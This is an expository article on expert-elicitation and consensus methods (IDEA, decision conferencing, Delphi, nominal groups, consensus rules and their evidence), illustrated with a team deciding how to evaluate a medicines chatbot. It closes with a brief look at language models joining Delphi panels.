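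*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use the IDEA protocol when designing clinical trials for rare diseases, where data are scarce. The protocol requires a problem owner who chooses the quantities to estimate and recruits the experts, a coordinator, a facilitator, and an analyst who processes the answers. One or two people can fill all four roles. The protocol recommends 10 to 20 experts. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks. Before the session, two independent specialists should check the questions for clarity, and the experts should receive a file of the available evidence.

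For each quantity, the experts then give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between their lowest and highest values. Jiang and colleagues recommend practising on something unrelated, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, and wording the real questions in terms the experts use at work, such as "out of 20 patients you see".

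Because people choose different levels of confidence, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. At 80%, the conversion is:

lower bound = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / confidence

upper bound = best + (highest − best) × 80 / confidence

Suppose the medicines team asks how many out of 1,000 patients on warfarin would do something dangerous after asking the chatbot about painkillers. A pharmacist gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 60 and a best estimate of 20, with 50% confidence. The analyst widens her range to match 80% confidence, which gives a low end of 4 (20 − 10 × 1.6) and a high end of 84 (20 + 40 × 1.6). An engineer answers 1, 5 and 2 with 80% confidence, so his range stays at 1 to 5. The analyst plots both sets of answers without names, and the facilitator asks why they differ so much. Perhaps the engineer assumed patients would mention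 the warfarin and the pharmacist assumed most wouldn't. After the discussion, the two experts answer the four questions again in private, and the analyst averages their final answers. If neither changed anything, the group's best estimate would be 11, with a range of 2.5 to 44.5.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), participants worked entirely remotely. They estimated 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef that researchers would later measure, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. The organisers held a teleconference on 1 March 2016 and gave participants two weeks to make their first estimates. They then divided the participants at random into eight groups of nine or ten, sent out graphs of each group's answers, and circulated comments by email for ten days. Final estimates were due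 on 4 April, so the elicitation took five weeks.

The comments show how discussion can correct errors that nobody would have noticed in a bare average. One participant had given 60 as the average number of starfish that divers would count on a two-minute tow, then realised the mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was closer to a different town, and lowered their best guess to 4. Both revised estimates were still too high, as the actual average was 0.14.

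Two of the 14 questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collected the data had reviewed them. The answers varied widely, and Hemming and colleagues had to clarify the wording before the second round. Without a discussion phase, they could have mistaken the variation for real uncertainty about the reef. The study also lost many participants. The organisers invited 305 people, of whom 101 returned consent forms, 76 gave first estimates and 58 stayed for the second round. They excluded the estimates of those who left between rounds, about a quarter of the participants, from the groups' averages.

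Averaging can hide disagreement. In the medicines example, the group's best estimate of 11 is more than twice the engineer's highest plausible value, so it isn't a view that he and the pharmacist share. Averaging the ends of people's ranges also tends to make the group look too certain, as Victoria Hemming warns in her slides for *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The alternative is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and pool the distributions. Jiang and colleagues think this may work better, but it is more complicated. A small team can avoid the choice by reporting the individual ranges beside the average.

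Other researchers have adapted IDEA to questions without a numerical answer. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which covered AI and the enhancement of human performance, 33 participants submitted issues that they considered novel, plausible and important. They scored the whole list in private, discussed it and scored it again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* followed a similar procedure. In both, participants tried to agree on what the terms meant but not on the scores, so that group pressure wouldn't distort individual judgements. An AI team could rank possible harms in this way. However, such scores are partly value judgements and can't be checked against a later measurement, as the starfish estimates were.

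### Decision conferencing

A decision conference is a meeting in which a group builds a numerical model of its options and argues about the results. Cameron Peterson and his colleagues at an American consultancy devised the method in the late 1970s, and Lawrence Phillips's unit at the London School of Economics (LSE) developed it further. In *Decision conferencing* (2006), Phillips describes a two-day event with an impartial facilitator who contributes nothing to the content. LSE says the event has no prepared presentations or fixed agenda. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance for UK government analysts, recommends setting aside at least half a day for all but the simplest cases.

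The participants bring a choice to make, some options and whatever evidence they have about those options. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends having enough participants to provide a variety of perspectives suited to the problem's complexity, but gives no number. The guide distinguishes the people whose preferences go into the model from subject experts, who advise on how well each option performs. One person can do both, as the pharmacists on the medicines team probably would, but should know which role they are speaking in. For example, a pharmacist is giving evidence when they say that a trial would reveal more about safe use, but stating a preference when they say that safe use matters more than speed.

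Say the team has agreed to study the chatbot's safety and now has to choose among three designs. It compares them on three criteria (here, aspects on which the designs differ, not pass marks). On each criterion, the group gives the best design 100 and the worst 0, then places the third somewhere between.

| Design | Evidence about safe use | Speed | Range of medicines | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
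| A model compares answers with leaflets | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Pharmacists read 200 answers | 50 | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| Trial with volunteers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Weight | 50% | 25% | 25% | |

The weights come from swing weighting. The facilitator asks the team which difference between worst and best matters most, and gives it 100 points. The team chooses the difference in evidence about safe use. It judges the differences in speed and range to be each half as important, so they get 50 points each. Dividing by the total of 200 gives the percentages in the table. The pharmacists' design scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

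The weight of each criterion should reflect how much the differences between the options matter, not how important the criterion is in general. The UK guidance gives the example of someone choosing a family car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it can't help them choose. Similarly, speed would hardly matter to the medicines team if all three designs could finish well before the launch.

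The group then changes the weights to see whether the result holds. Here it's fragile, because the trial overtakes the pharmacists' review once evidence about safe use gets more than about 55% of the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally. When members can't agree on a score or weight, the facilitator records their reasons and tests both values. If the same option wins either way, the group can leave the disagreement unresolved. Phillips calls the model a "tool for thinking" and encourages participants to say so when a result makes them uneasy, since either the model or their intuition may need to change. The group leaves with a ranking, a record of its reasons and, ideally, some commitment to the choice.

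The totals can look more objective than they are. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) warns that a quantitative model can obscure how people interpreted the evidence and how widely their preferences vary. Two members may both score the pharmacists' review at 50 for quite different reasons, so someone should write these down. Vague criteria are another risk. If nobody has defined "range of medicines", one person may score the number of drugs and another the number of dangerous combinations. A team can also count the same advantage twice, for instance by adding "ease of repeating the test" when this depends mostly on speed.

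Small errors can also change which option ranks first. In the UK guidance's worked example, one option's score changes from 40 to 80 between two tables without explanation. With the higher score, a modest change in the weights moves that option from second place to first. With the lower score, the same change doesn't move it into first place. A group that looked only at the final ranking would miss the error, which is a good reason to display the whole model throughout the meeting.

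### Which method for which job?

| Use | Delphi | Nominal group | IDEA | Decision conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating items | Good, if the first round is open | Good, and fast | Possible in the adapted form | Not its purpose, though options may emerge |
| Ranking items | Good for large or scattered panels | Good for a short list | Possible, using average scores | Too laborious for a long list |
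| Estimating probabilities | Suitable, and close to its original use | Poor | Best suited, because it records uncertainty | Takes estimates as inputs |
| Weighing trade-offs | Can collect views on desirability and feasibility | Gives an order but no sizes | Poor, because averages don't settle values | Best suited |

The methods also work well together. The medicines team could use a nominal group to list its constructs, IDEA to estimate how often patients are harmed, and a decision conference to choose the evaluation's design. The Government Analysis Function suggests using Delphi inside a decision conference when participants struggle to agree.

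The time required will often decide which method a team chooses. A 90-minute nominal group takes 15 hours of the ten members' combined time, while a two-day decision conference takes 20 working days of it. A Delphi study takes less of each person's time on any given day, but the results may arrive after the launch. For a small team that has to agree on its constructs this week, the nominal group technique is the obvious method to start with, preferably with more pharmacists and a few patients in the group.

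## When does a group count as having agreed?

A nominal group or Delphi panel produces ratings or ranks, and its organisers use a consensus rule to decide whether these amount to agreement. Several rules are in common use, and the same answers can meet one but not another.

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* points out that people also use "consensus" to mean either that a panel agrees with a statement or that its members agree with each other. If all ten members of the medicines team rate an item 2 out of 9 for importance, they agree with each other, but they haven't reached consensus under a rule that counts only high ratings.

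### One set of ratings, five rules

Suppose the team rates the item "score on a medical exam benchmark" from 1 (useless for the release decision) to 9 (essential). The eight engineers give 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7, and the two pharmacists give 2 and 1.

The most popular rule is percentage agreement:

agreement = 100 × (members who rate the item 7 or more) / (members who rate it)

The organisers declare consensus if the figure reaches a threshold, often 75%. Here the figure is 80%, so the item passes. The exact wording of the threshold can also matter. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required *more than* 80% agreement, and this item would fail under that rule.

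Another rule combines the median, which is the middle rating (or the average of the middle two), with the interquartile range:

IQR = Q3 − Q1

A quarter of the ratings lie at or below Q1 and a quarter at or above Q3, so a small IQR means that the middle half of the panel is close together. A team might require a median of at least 7 and an IQR of no more than 2. In order, the ratings are 1, 2, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9. The median is 7.5. Q1 is 7 (the middle of the lower five) and Q3 is 8 (the middle of the upper five), so the IQR is 1 and the team looks almost unanimous. Both figures would be exactly the same if the pharmacists had each given a 7. (Some software calculates quartiles differently and would give an IQR of 2.5, so a team should fix the formula as well as the threshold.)

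The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method includes a test for disagreement. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, created the method in the 1980s to judge when a medical procedure does more good than harm. Panellists rate each case from 1 to 9, meet to discuss the results, and rate again. A panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three members rate the case 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. A case with a median of 7 to 9 and no disagreement counts as appropriate. Any case with disagreement counts as uncertain, whatever its median. The medicines team's benchmark passes because only two members, the pharmacists, rated it at the bottom, while eight rated it at the top. An early version of the test, for nine-member panels, needed only two ratings at each end and would have counted this split as disagreement.

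Counting heads at each end has another weakness, because a member who gives a 6 drops out of the count. Suppose three of twelve panellists rate an item 1, one rates it 2, two rate it 3, four rate it 6 and two rate it 7. A panel of that size needs four ratings at each end, so the test finds no disagreement, although the panel is plainly divided. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore developed a measure based on the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles, the interpercentile range (IPR). It indicates disagreement if

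IPR > 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − C|

where C is the midpoint between the two percentiles. In the panel of twelve, the percentiles are 2.3 and 6, so the IPR is 3.7 and C is 4.15. The right-hand side comes to about 3.63, and the measure narrowly detects the disagreement. For the medicines team, the percentiles are 7 and 8, so the IPR is 1 against a limit of 6.1. The pharmacists have no influence here either.

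Some organisers add a limit on low ratings. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, a Delphi protocol, accepts a factor only if at least 70% of the experts rate it 7 or more and at most 15% rate it 3 or less. The benchmark fails this rule because 20% of the team rated it 3 or less. It would also fail a rule that at least half of each profession must rate an item 7 or more.

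| Rule | Result for the benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% rate it 7 or more | 80% | Pass |
| Median at least 7, IQR at most 2 | 7.5 and 1 | Pass |
| RAND/UCLA: median 7 to 9, without three or more ratings at each end | 7.5; eight high, two low | Pass |
| At least 70% high, at most 15% low | 80% and 20% | Fail |
| At least half of each profession rate it 7 or more | 8 of 8 engineers, 0 of 2 pharmacists | Fail |

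If the team chose its rule after seeing the ratings, either side could find a respectable one that gave the result it wanted.

### What the 80% hides

The 80% is the engineers' share of the team. If the team had five engineers and five pharmacists, and each profession rated the item as it did here, the figure would be 50% and the item would fail. The pooled percentage therefore depends on who was invited, and here it doesn't show whether anyone persuaded anyone else. It also hides that nobody gave a rating between 3 and 6, and that the two low ratings came from the pharmacists, the only people on the team who have seen what patients do with medicines.

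Before a RAND/UCLA panel meets, its moderator looks at who gave high ratings and who gave low ones. Cardiologists might favour a procedure that surgeons reject, which would be a real difference of opinion. Or panellists might have different patients in mind because the category "mild angina" covers two grades of chest pain. The moderator can then split the category and ask for new ratings. The medicines team could likewise split "exam score" into "exam score as a check on factual correctness" and "exam score as evidence of safe use". If the pharmacists then gave the first a 7 and the second a 1, much of the dispute was about what the item meant.

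Requiring support from each profession lets two people block an item that eight others want, and someone has to decide which groups count. Two pharmacists' ratings are also a poor guide to what pharmacists in general think. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) recommends at least ten participants in each expert group, and the protocol *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture* rules out meaningful comparisons between subgroups in a panel of 20. In a small team, a group rule works better for sending an item back for discussion than for making the final decision.

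### Agreement on a ranking

When members rank items instead of rating them, organisers can use Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of people, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank sum and the average rank sum. W is 1 if everyone ranks the items in the same order and 0 if the rank sums are all equal.

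In the medicines team's vote on five constructs, the rank sums were 17, 25, 32, 34 and 42, averaging 30. S is therefore 169 + 25 + 4 + 16 + 144 = 358, and W is 12 × 358 / (100 × 120), or about 0.36. That is weak agreement, which could come from ten people who all think differently or from two camps. The five members who put factual correctness first have a W of 0.74 among themselves, and the other five have 0.71. Sorting people by their answers is bound to raise W somewhat, but the ballots do look more like two camps than general confusion, and the overall W of 0.36 doesn't show this.

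Only 2% of the 287 health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed defined consensus with Kendall's W or a similar statistic.

### Agreement that doesn't last

Consensus means the answers are close together, and stability means they have stopped changing. A panel can have either without the other. If the medicines team gave the same ten ratings three times in a row, its views would be stable but still divided, and a fourth round would probably waste everyone's time.

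In *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) report a case of consensus without stability. They ran a three-round Delphi study to decide what researchers should disclose when they report a consensus exercise. An item needed support from at least 80% of respondents in at least two rounds. One item, on patient and public involvement, got 87.5% in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76% in the third. If the organisers had stopped voting on each item as soon as it reached 80%, they would have recorded a consensus that no longer held two months later.

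Ending the vote on an item early keeps questionnaires short. *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models* (Cacciamani, Eppler and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned Delphi study on the use of AI tools in academic work, with no second vote on items that at least 80% of the panel had endorsed in the first round. Without a second vote, nobody can find out whether support for those items would have lasted.

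The percentage of a group that agrees can also stay the same while members change their minds. If one engineer's rating dropped from 8 to 3 and one pharmacist's rose from 2 to 8, agreement on the benchmark would still be 80%. To check stability, organisers need to compare each person's answers between rounds.

In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) advise against continuing a Delphi panel until everyone agrees, because this can force a consensus and hide relevant disagreements. They prefer to fix the number of rounds beforehand. In an experiment by Barrios and colleagues, which Schifano and Niederberger describe, participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed agreement above 75%. This gives some support to the concern about forced consensus, since reporting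 a majority may help to produce a larger one even if nobody has offered a new argument.

### Where the thresholds come from

Of the 287 studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review, 81% used some form of percentage agreement. The thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The researchers said they had defined consensus in advance in 36% of the studies and afterwards in 3%. In the other 61%, they didn't say when they had defined it. The review included only studies with a stated definition of consensus, so practice across the whole field is probably worse.

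An earlier review, *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014), took a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from several disciplines. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, 72 defined it and 64 defined it in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares several reviews, gives the share with an advance definition as 88.9% for what appears to be the same sample. That is 64 of the 72 studies that defined consensus, but the share of all 100 studies is 64%. The other reviews in the comparison put the share between 43% and 47%.

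The median threshold in the 2014 review was also 75%, and some researchers have since adopted 75% for that reason, including the panel in *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*. But the median only shows what earlier researchers chose, and they may have had no better reason for their choice. In a team of ten, thresholds of 75% and 80% both require eight people to agree.

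A threshold also means little unless readers know the scale. Schifano and Niederberger describe how Lange and colleagues compared three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales. In 12% of the 287 studies, readers couldn't tell how the researchers had calculated the percentage.

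### Keeping the disagreement

A consensus rule may be the wrong tool for some questions. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for issues that have no single correct answer. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree, and try to identify their positions and underlying assumptions.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 experts in 2024. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. In the first round, the experts rated how likely and how desirable certain developments were, and could explain their answers. The researchers graded agreement as high, medium or low, with thresholds of 80%, 70% and 60%. The experts considered greater citizen participation desirable but unlikely. They broadly agreed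 that enforcement will matter more than technical details in keeping regulation relevant.

The study is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second. The researchers also asked new questions in the second round, admitted new experts and gave only general feedback, so nobody can tell whether individual views were stable. Schifano and Niederberger exclude surveys without feedback from their definition of a Delphi study, and this study comes close to being excluded.

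Still, an evaluation team could adopt the practice of rating "worth knowing" and "possible to measure" separately. If the case management team that settled on groundedness had done this, it would have had a record that it wanted to test relevance but couldn't yet.

A minority report takes less work. The people who lost the argument write down why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi study with an 85% threshold, reported the items that had not reached consensus after three rounds as areas of divergence. The pharmacists might write that exam questions don't show whether a patient will mention her warfarin, and that they would accept the benchmark if volunteers acted safely on high-scoring chatbots' answers.

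The team could also measure both factual correctness, using the exam benchmark, and safe use, using a trial with volunteers. This would produce evidence on the point they disagree about.

An engineer could fairly reply that the team has a fixed budget and a launch date, and that mapping its disagreements won't test anything. The benchmark is cheap enough that the team can probably afford it, but a trial may use up the money for everything else. Measuring both constructs may also only postpone the argument, as running every available metric does.

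The team does have to choose, but it doesn't have to call its choice a consensus. It can take a majority vote or ask a manager to decide, and record that the pharmacists objected. The disagreement can also help the team decide how to spend its budget. Users of the RAND/UCLA method use uncertain cases to identify where clinical trials would be most valuable. Similarly, the medicines team should consider studying the question that divides engineers from pharmacists before paying for more evidence on points that everyone accepts.

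### What a team should disclose

The ACCORD checklist that Gattrell and colleagues developed has 35 items and covers all kinds of consensus methods in health research. It concerns reporting, so it doesn't tell a team which rule to use. Companies that evaluate AI have no obligation to follow it, but several items would suit an internal record:

| What ACCORD says to report | What the medicines team might write |
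|---|---|
| Who chose the panel, and by what criteria | The product manager chose eight engineers and two pharmacists from the project |
| The definition of consensus and the reason for it | At least 75% rate an item 7 or more; common in Delphi studies |
| Whether members voted again on items that had passed | No |
| How many people took part in each step | Ten in the only round |
| Changes to the plan, and items modified or removed | "Safe use" removed after the vote because of cost |
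| Whether the organisers had a say in the decision | The product manager made the final choice |
| Conflicts of interest | The engineers' bonuses depend on a spring launch |

An outsider who read the right-hand column would have good reason to doubt the consensus, which makes the record useful.

Gattrell and colleagues applied the checklist to their own study, including its most awkward decision. After the panel failed to agree on the item about patients and the public, the 11-member steering committee voted unanimously to put it back. They argue that patient involvement is essential in many consensus exercises, and that the panel's comments showed confusion about terminology and about when the item applied. Because the paper reports the votes and the committee's reasons, critics could argue that a committee which overrules its panel has made the decision itself.

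The checklist has no item specifically for results by professional group, which matters for mixed teams. The medicines team could satisfy the item on final results by reporting 80% agreement and a median of 7.5, without mentioning that both pharmacists had rejected the benchmark. The team should add one line with the ratings from each profession.

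## Do structured groups agree more and judge better than ordinary meetings?

On questions with a checkable answer, Delphi panels have usually been more accurate than both ordinary meetings and the average answer of people who never communicate. The gains are inconsistent, though, and closer agreement is a poor indicator of them. A team might want three things from a structured method: convergence (members' answers move closer together), accuracy (the group's answer is close to the truth) and commitment (members accept the result and act on it). One can rise while another falls. In one experiment, the groups with the least accurate answers liked their method best.

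### Accuracy

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, counts the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Against "statistical groups", whose members answer alone while a researcher averages their estimates, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

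Rowe and Wright (2001) list the studies behind these scores in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, and the individual results favor Delphi less clearly than the totals do. Only five of the 12 wins over averaged individuals are significant increases in accuracy across rounds, and two of those five may come from the same data. In five more, Delphi did better most of the time or by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. The last two held only under certain conditions. In one, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

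One of the five wins over ordinary groups is a 1974 experiment by Andrew Van de Ven and Andrew Delbecq, which measured the number of ideas and the members' satisfaction, not accuracy. Without it, the count for accuracy is four to one. A study left out of the count favoured Delphi on almanac questions (facts that anyone can look up) and ordinary discussion on forecasts. The count also ignores the size of each win, and Rowe and Wright concede that the improvement may not justify the time and expense.

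*A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques in Groups* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) reports one of the experiments least favourable to structured groups. The researchers gave 324 students four numerical questions, including the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound. In the Delphi groups, students sat behind partitions and exchanged written estimates, each with one fact or reason. In the nominal groups, they presented their estimates in turn and discussed them briefly. A third set of students worked alone, and the researchers drew names from this pool to form groups on paper. Everyone answered three times, and each group's estimate was the mean of its members' answers.

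The nominal groups were significantly less accurate than the Delphi groups and the averaged individuals, who did about equally well. Groups of three, seven and eleven did not differ significantly in accuracy. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, also found that group size had no effect on how much people's forecasts improved after they saw other opinions. The medicines team may have good reasons to invite more people, but these experiments don't suggest that a larger group alone will improve its estimates.

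Confidence rose from one trial to the next in all three of Boje and Murnighan's conditions, while the raw estimates of the Delphi and nominal groups moved further from the correct answers. That drift is uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers counted both overestimates and underestimates as errors. The researchers suspected groupthink, but students who worked alone also became more confident, so part of the increase may come from answering the same question three times. A team shouldn't treat its growing confidence as evidence that it is right.

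Rowe and Wright object that no feedback could have helped much here, since students who know nothing about Jupiter have no good reasons for their answers to exchange. Two older studies they describe support this. Jolson and Rossow questioned staff of a computing company and naval personnel, and found that accuracy rose over the rounds on questions from the panel's own field and fell on others. Riggs asked students to forecast the margins of college football games, and Delphi helped more with the game they knew more about. So if eight engineers estimate how often patients on warfarin take ibuprofen, a second round could easily make their answer worse.

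### Better reasons or conformity?

Panel members' answers generally move closer together over Delphi rounds. It is hard to say whether they end up closer than they would in an ordinary meeting, because a meeting usually produces one joint answer and no record of what people privately think. It is more useful to compare panels that see different kinds of feedback. If people change their answers because they have learned something, seeing other members' reasons should help them more than seeing the average answer.

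Rowe and Wright tested this in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Participants forecast economic and political events and then had a chance to revise their forecasts. Before revising, some saw the group's means and medians, some saw other members' reasons without any averages, and some saw neither. Rowe and Wright report that accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. These people changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The people who saw averages made larger changes that did not tend to improve their forecasts.

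Conformity could explain the larger changes in the averages condition, but the people who saw nothing also made larger changes, with nobody to conform to. Some of the movement in any second round is probably just people guessing again. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that reasons help than it does that averages make people give in. The study by Barrios and colleagues in the last section, in which reported majorities above 75% attracted more people, is more direct evidence of pressure.

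Other experiments also suggest that feedback improves judgement more when it includes facts or reasons than when it includes only statistics. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), participants in RAND's experiments answered 20 general knowledge questions and could revise their answers after feedback. Giving them individual percentiles improved their answers no more than giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding one relevant fact to the median and quartiles significantly increased accuracy, and people changed more of their answers. A 1974 study by Best, cited by Rowe and Wright, found some evidence that giving people averages with reasons leads to better judgements than giving them averages alone.

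Seeing the average can still improve a panel's estimate, even if it teaches members nothing about the subject, provided that the most accurate members keep their estimates. Suppose four members of the medicines team estimate how many of 1,000 patients will do something dangerous, and a later trial shows that the answer is 20. They say 20, 40, 50 and 60, so the mean is 42.5. The facilitator reports only the mean. The member who said 20 knows the subject and keeps her estimate, while the others each move halfway to the mean, to 41.25, 46.25 and 51.25. The new mean is about 39.7, slightly closer to the truth. But if the member who said 60 keeps that estimate and the other three move halfway, the mean rises to about 44.7.

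A facilitator can't tell from convergence alone whether a group's estimates have improved. That depends on whether the people who hold out are the ones who know most. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that members with more accurate first answers changed them less. They found no sign that the most confident members changed least, although an earlier study had. A team can't check this at the time because it doesn't yet know who is right, so it has good reason to ask the highest and lowest estimators to explain their answers. Rowe and Wright also tentatively recommend collecting anonymous reasons from everyone, because two people can give the same number for different reasons.

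The IDEA protocol follows much of this advice, and the Great Barrier Reef exercise showed that its discussion phase can remove a gross error. But one or two corrections aren't enough to tell how often discussion introduces new errors.

### What only one member knows

Exchanging reasons helps only if people mention reasons that others lack. Bolger and colleagues, citing Stasser and Titus (1985), say that one known failing of group judgement is that members keep their unique information to themselves and concentrate on what they all know already.

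This can produce a unanimous mistake. Suppose the medicines team has to choose between an exam benchmark and a trial with volunteers. All ten members know two points in favour of the benchmark, that it's cheap and that it's quick. Three members each know a different point in favour of the trial. A pharmacist knows that patients rarely mention their warfarin unless someone asks. One engineer has noticed that the exam questions are on a public website, so the model may have seen the answers. Another knows that the pilot users often misread the dosing table. If every point counts equally, the trial wins by three to two. But those three members each know two points for the benchmark and only one for the trial, and the other seven know none for the trial, so all ten arrive preferring the benchmark. If they then talk about cost and speed, they will become more certain, and the benchmark will pass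 under any consensus rule.

A Delphi panel that received only averages would make the same mistake, because the feedback would show that everybody prefers the benchmark. Silent writing and equal turns ought to do better, since the pharmacist's fact goes on the flip chart even if nobody else has thought of it. That depends on what the facilitator asks, though, because ten people asked "Which test should we use?" will all write "the benchmark". She has a chance of hearing all three points if she asks "What do you know about either test that others here may not?" She should also ask before anyone states a preference, because people who have just heard that they are alone may decide that their fact isn't important.

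### Do members accept the result?

The best known comparison of all three kinds of group is a 1974 experiment by Van de Ven and Delbecq, who were testing their own method, the nominal group technique. *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes* (2014), a student's blog summary of the experiment, describes 420 people in 60 groups of seven, with 20 groups for each method. The groups had to write a job description for part-time counsellors in student dormitories.

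The nominal and Delphi groups produced similar numbers of unique ideas, and both produced significantly more than the ordinary groups. Members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied, and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the Delphi and ordinary groups. According to the summary, the Delphi participants missed the social contact. This task is closer to the medicines team's first job, listing what might matter, than estimating Jupiter's diameter is. However, the number of unique ideas doesn't measure their quality, and an evaluation team that lists 40 concerns may still omit the one that injures a patient.

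Boje and Murnighan's students also rated the nominal technique best for effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom, although it had produced the least accurate answers. They presumably found talking to people less dull than working behind a partition. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether nominal or ordinary groups leave people more satisfied. It also reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence a nominal group's final vote. Although the ballots are private, an engineer who sighs when the facilitator reads out "trial with volunteers" could influence the result, because everyone hears the sigh before voting.

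Satisfaction is only a rough guide to commitment, because people can enjoy a 90-minute session and then ignore the result. A better measure would be whether the engineers had paid for the trial they voted for within three months, but one-off experiments with students can't provide it.

In a 1979 study described by Rowe and Wright, Miner multiplied the quality of each group's solution by its members' acceptance of it. On this measure, groups whose leaders had been instructed in directing a discussion did significantly better than Delphi panels. Multiplying lets high acceptance make up for lower quality. For example, a solution rated 6 for quality and 8 for acceptance would score 48, while one rated 8 and 5 would score 40. That is a defensible way to judge a plan that colleagues have to carry out, but a bad way to judge an estimate of how many patients will be harmed. The study also suggests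 that a well-led meeting is a serious alternative to a structured method, and untrained chairs may be part of the reason ordinary meetings look poor.

### From known answers to choices about what to measure

To score accuracy, researchers must measure how far an answer is from a true value. Only some of the questions an evaluation design team faces have a true value, so the evidence supports different methods at different stages.

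| The medicines team's question | Could anyone check the answer? | Relevant experiments |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 1,000 patients on warfarin will act dangerously? | Yes, with a trial | Accuracy studies, if the panel knows the subject |
| Do chatbots with high exam scores also lead patients to act safely? | Yes, with data on both | The same |
| What might go wrong? | In part, as incidents reveal omissions | Counts of unique ideas |
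| Is one dangerous action in 500 answers acceptable? | No | None that measure accuracy |

The main explanation for why Delphi panels improve also doesn't apply to the last question. On factual questions, the people who hold out are often those who know more, and the average moves towards them. When the team has to decide how much harm is tolerable, a pharmacist who won't change her answer may just care more about the patients who get hurt. If the others move towards her, or she gives in to them, no measurement can show that the group has improved. She may have changed her mind for a good reason or because she was tired of being in the minority.

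The accuracy studies are still relevant to choosing a construct, because much of the argument about safe use rests on predictions, such as whether patients will follow the advice and whether a cheaper test would reveal the same problems. A team that gets these predictions right will be left with a smaller disagreement about values. Using Delphi to average judgments about facts and values together would hide which had changed.

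Most of the experiments also used students with nothing at stake, and none of those described here involved people designing an AI evaluation. Rowe and Wright point out that members of a real group care about the result and know something about each other's strengths, which might make an open meeting more valuable than it appears in the laboratory. Familiarity could equally make the meeting worse, because colleagues also know who decides on promotions.

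Rowe and Wright also complain that laboratory studies often test a weak version of Delphi, using novices and leaving out the reasons behind panelists' answers. The complaint is fair, but if these simplified panels are too unlike real Delphi for their failures to count against it, their successes shouldn't count for much either.

A direct test would need perhaps 40 teams to design an evaluation of the same product. Half, chosen at random, would use a nominal group, and the rest would meet as they normally do. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used could then compare the designs with problems that later emerged when people used the product. This would be expensive, but a large company that builds many products could do it gradually.

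### Language models on the panel

In 2025, researchers began adding language models to Delphi panels or replacing the panels with them. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside small groups of senior experts. Google funded the study and employed both researchers.

They first tested whether the model could reproduce six published expert consensus statements, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and low back pain. They instructed it to use only public sources from before each panel met. The results section reports that the model fully matched 38 of 40 statements (95%) and partly matched the other two, but the discussion section gives 84% of 32 items for the same test. Next, six sleep clinicians and the model rated 20 statements about insomnia. The model's rating was on the same side as the clinicians' majority for 19 of them. The exception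 concerned a newer class of sleeping drug. The model endorsed it without reservation, while the clinicians were divided and worried about the lack of long-term data.

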